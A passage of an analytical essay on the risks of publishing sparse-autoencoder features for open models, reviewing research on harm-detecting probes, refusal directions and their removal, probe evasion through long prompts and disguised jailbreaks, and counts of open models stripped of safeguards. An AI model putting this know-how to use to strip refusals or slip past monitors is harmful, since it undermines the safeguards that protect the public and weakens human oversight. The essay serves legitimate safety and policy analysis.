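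Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such accidents equally well. They also compared SAE features with probes on many datasets. The features occasionally performed better, but adding them to a mix of simpler detectors did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues, summarising this work, write that SAE features had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, or possibly when there was little training data.

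Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most such comparisons use clean labels and inputs similar to those in training, so they may underestimate how well SAE features work in practice. The point about labels is reasonable, since content moderators disagree with each other and make mistakes. The point about inputs is less convincing, because in Google DeepMind's tests, SAE features fell furthest behind on unfamiliar inputs.

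### Probes in production

Google DeepMind's later work on its own product found monitoring harder than the near-perfect probe had suggested. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. A second language model could read every prompt instead, but if it is as capable as the first, it can double the cost of running the service. A probe adds only a small calculation because it uses activations that Gemini already computes. The best probes had error rates comparable to those of the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

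Prompt length was the main problem. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a simple linear probe averages its score over all of them. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and harmless tokens score −1. If half of a 40-token prompt is harmful, the average is 2, well above zero. If someone pastes the same 20 harmful tokens into 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1.

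The obvious remedy is to take the highest score instead of the average, but this leads to false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single stray token has less influence. The table compares it with the simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier:

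| Type of input | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
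| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that become harmful gradually | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests newly disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in the very long prompts. It also missed 70% of the requests with known jailbreaks, whereas the probe for Gemma handled unfamiliar jailbreaks almost perfectly. The two studies differ in model, subject and method, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they show that a high score on one set of unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee a high score on another.

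The selected probe detected 97% of the attacks in very long prompts, although its training data included no prompts of that length. Training a probe on such prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much. Requests disguised in new ways remained a serious weakness, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

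The researchers set the flagging threshold so that false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. They therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. Another cascade had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used probes of this kind in Gemini.

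In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic protected its Claude models with separate classifiers, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. When each detector was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the probe resisted attacks nearly as well as the separate classifiers.

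Combining the probe with a classifier improved robustness and reduced compute, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. If two detectors each missed 20% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, only 4% of attacks would get past both. Real detectors' mistakes overlap more than this, but a probe that takes little compute can add protection even when it isn't the best detector available.

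### What defenders gain from publication

Google and Anthropic can use a probe without releasing it, because it reads activations on their own servers. Keeping the probe private also makes it harder for attackers to test attacks against it. Restrictions on publishing features for open models would therefore do little to hinder monitoring at these companies.

People who run open models, by contrast, have to supply their own monitor. With good labelled examples, they can train a linear probe on their own machine, and evidence from Google DeepMind suggests it would usually detect a known type of harm better than published SAE features. But good examples can be hard to get. For its cyber probes, Google had attack requests labelled by security experts and ordinary prompts from its own services, while a hospital or a small software company has neither. It could start with published probes and features,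 but it would still have to test them on its own languages and kinds of input.

Researchers depend more heavily on published SAE suites, because training an SAE takes a lot of compute and a probe can't replace it for exploration. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model a developer wants to monitor. The developer could use an SAE for a small open model to check a dataset, then train a probe for a larger model on the corrected data.

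## Whether a feature that detects harm also controls refusal

Premise 2 is that writing to a feature found for detection can weaken a safeguard. In an open model, the obvious safeguard to consider is refusal, since it comes with the weights. Whether the premise is true depends on the feature, because researchers use the term "safety feature" for signals with different functions. Suppressing some of them should make a model more dangerous, while suppressing others should make it safer.

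### Four signals that share a name

To treat a request for a letter threatening a neighbour differently from a request for a birthday letter, a chat model needs activations that differ in some way that tracks the harm. This section calls that difference harm recognition, without implying that the model understands harm as people do. If refusal depends on this signal, suppressing it should make the later layers process the threat like a birthday greeting, and the model should refuse less often. Otherwise, refusals should stay as they were.

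Toxic output is a tendency to write threats and insults. Suppressing a feature for this tendency should make the letter milder, consistent with the results for SCAR and OpenAI's toxic persona feature.

The refusal decision is the signal that makes the model begin with an apology instead of writing the letter. Without that signal, the model would probably write it, even if its activations still mark the request as harmful.

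A separate program calculates a monitor's reading, so switching the monitor off doesn't alter the model. Steering the model along the monitor's direction affects refusals only if later layers use that direction to determine whether the model refuses.

A single feature can have more than one of these roles, and its label rarely shows which ones it has. For example, a feature labelled "threats" because it is active in threatening passages could respond to threats in the request, promote threats in the answer, or both.

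### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters depended largely on one direction. When they removed that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

The finding does not show what the direction represents. A well-trained chat model refuses almost every harmful request and answers almost every harmless one, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both. If the model represented harm and refusal the same way, any good detector of harmful requests would also work well for removing refusals, and premise 2 would be true almost by definition.

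Later work has also complicated the idea of a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, which contains all directions of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

where the $b_i$ are fixed directions and the $\lambda_i$ set how much of each to include. With $k = 1$ the cone is a single direction. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

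*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving hate speech or crime, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person. Each kind had its own direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

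Adding any of these directions had about the same effect on how often a model refused. The directions differed mainly in the style of response they produced. The one for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion.

Sparse autoencoders suggested a possible explanation, since a small set of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, while a longer list of specialised features went with particular styles or subjects. The autoencoders' features could also reproduce each refusal direction closely, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. Removing what the 11 kinds had in common ended 70 to 87% of the models' refusals of harmful requests. Refusal therefore involves more than a single direction, but neither study gives much reason to think this makes it harder to remove.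 If every direction in a five-dimensional cone controls refusal, there are more ways to interfere with it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need cases in which a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined two Llama chat models and one Qwen chat model at two points in the prompt. The first was the last token of the user's request, and the second came slightly later, after the standard markers that tell the model to begin its answer.

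When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations thus mainly reflected harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction for each. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.012, ignoring the sign, so 0.1 is a weak relation but stronger than chance would give.

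Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the two directions did different things. The researchers therefore added a question to each prompt, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Suppressing the harmfulness direction made the model judge harmful requests harmless, but suppressing the refusal direction did not.

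A monitor can use the harm signal even when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which compares an activation $h$ at the end of the request with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

It averages $s$ over the layers and flags the request if the average is positive. It detected 42%, 65% and 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks on the three models. Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text, detected 0%, 7% and 18%. But on the Qwen model, the method based on $s$ detected only 54% of jailbreaks that used prompt templates, compared with 91% for Llama Guard. Persuasion jailbreaks were hard for both to detect, and some changed the harm signal as well as the refusal signal.

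Zhao and colleagues also retrained a model to accept harmful requests. The harm score stayed almost the same, so Latent Guard would still have flagged those requests. A company that runs models uploaded by other people could therefore use a harm-based monitor even on models that no longer refuse. However, the test covered only narrow retraining, and someone trying to defeat the monitor could train the model against it.

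Models also seem to recognize harm before refusal training. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested five Mamba models, which process text without the attention used in transformers. They were base models, which had not yet gone through chat training, and had 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Linear probes detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also found evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes in a multilingual model. The model recognised harm in the middle layers in similar ways across languages. The harm directions for different Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English one. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers and nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. Refusal could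 therefore vary between languages even when recognition did not. In the Hindi case from *Safe-SAIL*, by contrast, the harm features were weak. Together, these results suggest that a model may fail to refuse in a language either because it recognises harm poorly or because recognition doesn't lead to refusal. A monitor based on harm features would help only in the second case.

### How recognition can still drive refusal

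These findings may seem to make premise 2 false for detectors of harm, since the detector and the refusal use different directions. That would be a mistake. A later layer can read one direction and write to another. Suppose that $m$ is the strength of the harm signal in a middle layer, and that a later layer writes a refusal signal $f$ along a direction at right angles to it:

$$f = 2\max(0,\; m - 1)$$

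Suppose also that the model refuses if $f$ is above 2. For a harmful request with $m = 3$, $f$ is 4 and the model refuses. If someone reduces $m$ to 1, $f$ falls to 0 and the model answers, but the reading of a monitor based on $m$ falls too. If someone instead sets $f$ to 0 directly, the model also answers, but $m$ is still 3 and the monitor still works. The cosine between the two directions is 0 throughout. Researchers therefore can't tell from geometry alone whether a detection feature drives refusal. They have to change the feature and see whether refusal changes.

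In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) distinguished features tied to particular kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs, from features more directly involved in refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the harm features made the models less likely to begin with a refusal. It also suppressed the refusal features, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features.

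This is the clearest evidence for premise 2, but it has two limits. First, Yeo and colleagues chose features for their connection with refusal, so the result may not extend to features found by looking for toxic text. Second, in Llama, suppressing the features for particular harms had little effect on refusal when the researchers held the shared refusal features at their original values. This suggests that harm recognition influences refusal mostly through the refusal features, as in the toy model.

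The two kinds of feature also help with detection. Yeo and colleagues report that probes using them generalised better to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's results were less favourable to SAE features, although the models and tests differed.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked which information refusal depends on. He first used stories, fables and ethical judgements to identify a broad set of directions for moral content. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, this content formed before chat training, while the refusal direction appeared mostly afterwards. The refusal direction's cosine similarity with its nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, though this was above his chance benchmark of 0.070.

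To test causation, he took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied parts of the activations from one request to the other. The model's moral judgement kept changing as he copied more of the moral content, but its tendency to refuse soon levelled off at about the point reached by copying a single harm direction. Roughly three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral content. Consistent with this, OLMo-3's moral judgement score moved by only 0.02 when it lost its refusals, although it had initially refused only a quarter of the requests in that test.

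In OLMo-3, then, a feature for general morality would be a poor way to remove refusals, while a feature for harm might work. This may not hold for other models. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use broad moral content when refusing, and the results for Qwen 2.5 7B were unclear. The smaller gpt-oss model writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning could lead it to refuse or to comply. The detailed causal test covers one model and a few requests, so these differences between model families are tentative.

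Adding harm signals gives similarly mixed results. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, nearly as many as adding the refusal direction did, but it had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen 2. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harm direction once, in a middle layer, no longer affected refusal words by the end of the model.

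### Features of the input and features of the output

A feature can also detect harm without having much influence on what the model does next. Arad and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, the features that track words in the prompt ("input features") were rarely the ones that promote words in the answer ("output features"). They report only that "a few" features did both, without giving a precise rate.

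Detection is a poor guide to control. One late-layer feature scored zero as an input feature for words about hair, so someone looking for a hair detector would have passed over it, but amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Even features that score high on both detection and control can behave strangely. Amplifying one for the word "contact" made the model write repeatedly about lenses.

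Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. This matters for toxicity features because the Qwen classifier worked best in the middle and later layers. A mid-layer toxicity feature may represent an intermediate step that word-based tests miss, so a low score from Arad and colleagues' method would not show that suppressing the feature is harmless.

Detection features are usually chosen by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour, which is a poor way to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the most effective for controlling it. The Qwen Team chose its toxicity features by this kind of correlation.

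However, the method can find features that control refusal if it selects them for their correlation with refusal itself. Joad and colleagues rated features by how much more often they were active before the model refused harmful requests than before it answered harmless ones. This is the same calculation as the Qwen Team's, applied to different examples. Amplifying the ten best features together raised refusal rates in both Gemma and Llama, whereas amplifying random features had a much weaker effect. Language models described several of the widely shared features as responding to "harmful requests" or "prohibited content", which suggests detection. They described a few of these features in terms of harm in one dataset and the model's limited abilities in another. The examples used to select a feature are therefore a better guide to its likely effect than its description is.

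### Using features to strengthen refusal

A link between features and refusal can also help defenders. In an early attempt, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They examined the features that were active when the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Five of the features in their sample influenced refusal, while the others were active but had no influence on it.

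Simply pushing a model towards refusal can make it refuse harmless requests too. Arditi and colleagues describe a Gemma model that, after such a push, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Joad and colleagues measured the problem on 200 prompts, half of which the model should have refused. At the strengths they report for Gemma, it refused 92 to 100% of the prompts it should have refused and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones.

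Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tried to avoid this by changing two sets of features at once. The method suppresses features that support the harmful answer the model has started to write, choosing them separately for each prompt. It also amplifies features that are active when the model writes refusals, but only at the start of the answer. An optional gate reads features of the prompt and turns the steering on only if the prompt looks harmful.

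The main test, on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, used 900 harmful requests in plausible disguises. One asked for help laundering money under the pretext of running a crowdfunding campaign for a film. The table compares REINS with O'Brien and colleagues' method, which Ding and colleagues adapted to the same model. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken text | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
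|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' method | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| REINS without the gate | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 35.1% |
| REINS with the gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 40.0% |

The older method reduced harmful answers partly by garbling the text, and didn't increase refusals. REINS turned most harmful answers into clear refusals. Without the gate, it lowered scores on each ability test by about five percentage points, changed many answers to harmless prompts and caused more needless refusals. The gate removed nearly all of these side effects. This is a good use of detection features, since their reading determines when to intervene and ordinary users hardly notice the intervention.

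The comparison is somewhat unfair to O'Brien and colleagues because their method was designed for a chat model that already refused, and Qwen3.5-4B-Base had few refusals to strengthen. The starting rate of 90% is high because Ding and colleagues revised the prompts until this model answered most of them harmfully. Without REINS, the model gave harmful answers to about half the requests in three existing collections of harmful prompts, and REINS reduced that share substantially. Even with REINS, over a quarter of the disguised requests received harmful answers.

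Ding and colleagues' results are also directly relevant to premise 2. Suppressing the features that supported harmful answers made the model safer, even without amplifying the refusal features, although many of the safer answers were not explicit refusals. The two sets of features did not overlap in the 4-billion-parameter model and overlapped by only 0.04% in a smaller one.

Yeo and colleagues had suppressed features for harm and found that refusals became weaker. The results probably differ because they used chat models and features that help trigger refusal, whereas Ding and colleagues chose features that were helping a base model write a harmful answer. Either set could be labelled "harm", so the label alone isn't enough to tell whether suppression will make a model safer or more dangerous. The page for *REINS-SAE*, the autoencoders released with the paper, warns that its quality checks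 "do not establish the semantics or safety of any individual feature".

### When a detection feature is a means of removal

Premise 2 is true of only some features. A feature that detects harm can be used to remove safeguards if later layers of the same model use it to trigger refusal. Researchers have found direct evidence of this in small chat models, for features they selected for their connection with refusal. There is much less evidence for features selected only because they respond to toxic text.

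The Qwen Team tested Qwen-Scope's toxicity features as classifiers. For six of the seven models, it trained the autoencoders on the base version, which precedes most refusal training. These autoencoders might represent refusal poorly, since OLMo-3's refusal direction formed largely after that stage. But this is weak protection against removing safeguards, because Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on base models to find refusal features in chat models.

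The table applies the distinction to the harder cases.

| Feature or signal | Is it a means of removing refusals? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal decision, read in order to count or study refusals | Yes | Arditi and colleagues found this in 13 open chat models |
| Harm features that trigger refusal features | Yes, but the strength varies | Yeo and colleagues found a clear effect in two chat models, though it depended on the refusal features in Llama |
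| Features more active before refusals than before ordinary answers | Probably | Joad and colleagues strengthened refusal by amplifying them |
| Broad moral content | Mostly not in OLMo-3, possibly in Llama | Reblitz-Richardson's causal test covers only OLMo-3 |
| Features that support a harmful answer while the model writes it | No, suppressing them made answers safer | Ding and colleagues tested this mainly in base models |
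| Features that respond to words in the prompt but barely affect the answer | Unlikely | Arad and colleagues found weak steering, but did not test refusal |
| A separate monitor that someone switches off | No, the model stays the same | This follows from how monitors work |
| A harm probe's direction, used for steering | Depends on the model | Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction affected refusal strongly in Llama 3 and weakly in two other models |
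| Qwen-Scope's toxicity features | Untested | The Qwen Team measured how well they classify text |
| Harm features in the largest open models | Untested | The experiments that separate harm from refusal used much smaller models |

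## How much a published tool adds to what is already possible

A published feature that lets someone weaken an open model's refusals adds nothing to the danger if that person could have used another method, downloaded a copy that someone else had altered, or found the same information online. Premise 4, that publication adds appreciably to what misusers can already do, therefore depends on how good these alternatives are.

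### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm expected with a release minus the harm expected without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply this idea to open models. They ask how much extra risk society bears because of such models compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other baseline. The same subtraction works for features published for a model that is already open. A simplified version is

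$$\Delta H = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,s\,d$$

where $N$ is the number of people who want to misuse the model. Without publication a share $p_0$ of them obtain a version that doesn't refuse, and with publication a share $p_1$ do. Of those who obtain it, a share $s$ cause harm that they couldn't have caused without the model, and $d$ is the average harm each of them does.

Suppose there are $N = 1{,}000$ people, and an unrestricted model raises each person's chance of success by $s = 2$ percentage points. If publication raises the share of people with such a model from $p_0 = 90\%$ to 91%, ten more people get one, and the expected number of extra successes is 0.2. If it raises the share from $p_0 = 10\%$ to 60%, 500 more people get one, and the expected number is 10. The published features could be identical in both cases. Other ways of removing safeguards, and models already altered to remove them,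 increase $p_0$, so publication adds less. Information that people can find without a model reduces $s$.

The formula leaves out some effects of convenience. An easy method may increase $N$ by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried, but they may be less capable of doing harm than those who were already trying.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for a full assessment: describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked against this list were incomplete. In their own assessments, they judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers and defenders had long had tools for this, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their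 consent. Someone can train an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share it, people with no expertise can use it more easily than photo-editing software.

Two studies from 2024 found that language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for biological weapons, compared with the internet. Those studies are too old to show whether this is true of current models. Newer assessments often lack a baseline, and Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models.

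### The claim of no new risk

Arditi and colleagues previewed their work on the refusal direction in an April 2024 online post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and wrote that they did not think disclosure introduced new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a little further training on harmful examples could cheaply undo a chat model's safety training. The developers of every chat model in the study had also released its base version, which had no safety training.

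This claim was correct about what was possible. But the post also described the new approach as simpler and cheaper than existing ones, and a cheaper method can attract people who would not have used an expensive one.

One of the project's supervisors had thought publication was clearly fine, because anyone who really wanted an altered model would retrain one, and one such person could supply everybody else. In a later comment on the post, they wrote that they had been wrong, since there was "real demand" for the approach. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had names referring to an adaptation of it, and three had more than 100,000 downloads each. The supervisor guessed that people preferred the approach because it was easier and cheaper than retraining, and because others had written good software and tutorials.

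They still believed that altered models would have been available without the paper, and that it had made no big difference. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, although they volunteered the mistake about demand. The argument that one person is enough also applies to the figure of 5,000, because if a single altered copy can serve everyone, another hundred copies of the same model add little to anyone's options. But when more people remove safeguards, altered versions of new models do appear sooner and in greater variety.

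### Counts of altered models

Since then, journalists and researchers have published several counts. NPR reported one in May 2026 in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News. That month, the Financial Times quoted usage figures from the maker of an automated removal tool, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure for models whose labels indicate missing safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) is an academic study of such models in cybercrime. The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the private lab 10a Labs.

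| Source | What it covers on Hugging Face | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Altered models among more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| WXXI News (NPR) | Models altered with the refusal-direction approach | Over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024 |
| The Irish Times (Financial Times) | Models made with one automated tool since 2025, according to its maker | More than 3,500, with 13 million downloads |
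| Stokel-Walker | Models labelled as having no safeguards, July 2026 | More than 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | Altered models, copies, mixtures and datasets, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360, including 3,471 original altered models |

These numbers measure different things, so they should not be added together. Only 28% of the items that 10a Labs found were original alterations. Most of the others were compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, and each original had 2.4 such copies on average. 10a Labs used a language model to classify everything it found and did not check the results against human judgements. The toolmaker wants his software to be popular, which may bias his figures.

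Downloads are an even rougher measure, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 per altered model. But the ten most popular models each had about 2.6 million or more, together at least a seventh of the total, so the typical altered model probably has far fewer downloads than the average.

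The growth also began before the refusal-direction finding. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, people created 42 altered models in April 2023, a year before the post appeared, and 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs has much lower figures for original models, averaging about 89 a month from January 2024 until the automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The two sources evidently count differently, but both show strong growth.

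The automated tool accounts for a large part of the recent rise. According to 10a Labs, it produced 54% of the new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, other or unidentified methods still produced about 155 models a month, well above the average of 89 over the previous 22 months. Some of this increase may have happened without the tool, since monthly output could already have been growing during those 22 months. The tool could also have drawn in people who then used other methods.

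The number of new applications built on altered models on GitHub, a website for sharing code, rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs connects this with a service that made it easier to install models of all kinds. Easier installation therefore seems to have mattered more to application developers than the number of altered models available.

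### Possible, easier and more harmful

These counts are good evidence that removing safeguards became easier, but they can't show that the 2024 finding made it possible, because people were already doing it. According to 10a Labs, the number of accounts producing altered models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 after the automated tool appeared. The Financial Times used the tool to remove the safeguards from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

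Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a job that once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory now takes a $400 laptop. His company gains from concern about the problem, and his comparison probably exaggerates the earlier difficulty, because researchers had already shown that retraining was cheap. But the newspaper's test supports his general point.

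Evidence of increased harm is much weaker. NPR calls it anecdotal in a report carried by WXXI News. In one case, according to the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an unrestricted model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. In another, Alice found a post on a cybercrime forum recommending the automated tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that an altered model helped anyone commit a crime, or that the same help was unavailable elsewhere.

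The Financial Times and Alice also tested what altered models would write. One answered a question about a chemical attack, produced code for stealing credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. These responses confirm that the alteration worked, but the article doesn't establish whether the chemical attack answer or the code would have been useful to a criminal or added anything to what a web search would find. The abuse stories are different because the text is itself the harmful product. The user needs no laboratory, accomplice or further skill, so $s$ is high and making safeguards easier to remove leads more directly to harm.

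10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built with altered models. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or malware. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The malicious applications are evidence that some developers intend harm, but an application's code doesn't show whether anyone used it successfully. Security researchers also use altered models to study attacks, and a terrorism researcher told NPR that law enforcement might use them to simulate terrorist plots.

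The lack of documented harm is not strong evidence that open-weight models are safe. People run them on their own computers, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see what they ask. A serious attack might also be too rare to show up in a few years of data, even if altered models had doubled its probability. *Beyond the Binary* notes that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety.

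### No sign of published features

There is no evidence that any of this growth relied on published sparse autoencoder (SAE) suites. 10a Labs names three kinds of method: suppressing refusal directions, retraining, and blending altered models with others. None requires an SAE. Arditi and colleagues also found the refusal direction without one, by calculating it from the model's activations.

Someone may still have used a published SAE suite to remove safeguards. 10a Labs found no indication of the method used for about 730 of the original models (21%), and it searched only public sites, so it would have missed anything people made and kept private. Still, if SAE suites had become a popular way to remove safeguards, tutorials, tools and model descriptions would probably mention them, as they do the refusal-direction approach.

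The history of that approach is relevant to the debate about publishing interpretability research because a finding about a model's internal workings led to a widely used way to remove refusal. But Arditi and colleagues published a finding about refusal itself and demonstrated how to remove it. Someone who wanted to misuse an SAE suite would have much more work to do, because its dictionary contains tens of thousands of features that were not chosen for any particular purpose. The history is therefore a better guide to the effects of publishing a tested refusal feature than to the effects of publishing an SAE suite.

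### Larger models raise the stakes

Even a small increase in access could matter if the models were dangerous enough. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how this danger changes with model size. It tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, each before and after its safeguards were removed.

They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. The second was a collection of 1,111 openly harmful requests in the same three fields, for which they recorded how often the model complied. Multiplying the two results gives a score for "effective dangerous capabilities":

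$$\text{effective capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

A model scores low if it knows little or if it refuses to help. The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance with harmful biology requests was typically below 5% in the original models and as high as 95% in the altered ones. Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while the altered models' scores rose with size. Testing only the original models would have shown almost none of this increase. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

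Accuracy understates the increase in knowledge, because each question has four options and a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would score $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 55\%$, and one that knew 80% would score $0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 85\%$. On the simple assumption that models guess at random when they don't know the answer, the largest model knew twice as many answers as the smallest.

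The study also suggests why the refusal-direction approach is popular. Retraining lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the refusal-direction approach left it almost unchanged in the models on which Dombrowski and colleagues could test it. Arditi and colleagues therefore overlooked a possible advantage in quality, as well as convenience, when they claimed no new risk. The quality test used only 100 trivia questions, so it is weak evidence of how well the altered models handle long or difficult tasks.

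Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a proxy. It is based on the assumption that a model that answers harmless questions about a subject can answer harmful ones equally well, which may overstate the danger. Building a weapon also takes much more than answering questions. The models had ordinary refusal training, so the results might differ for a model with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

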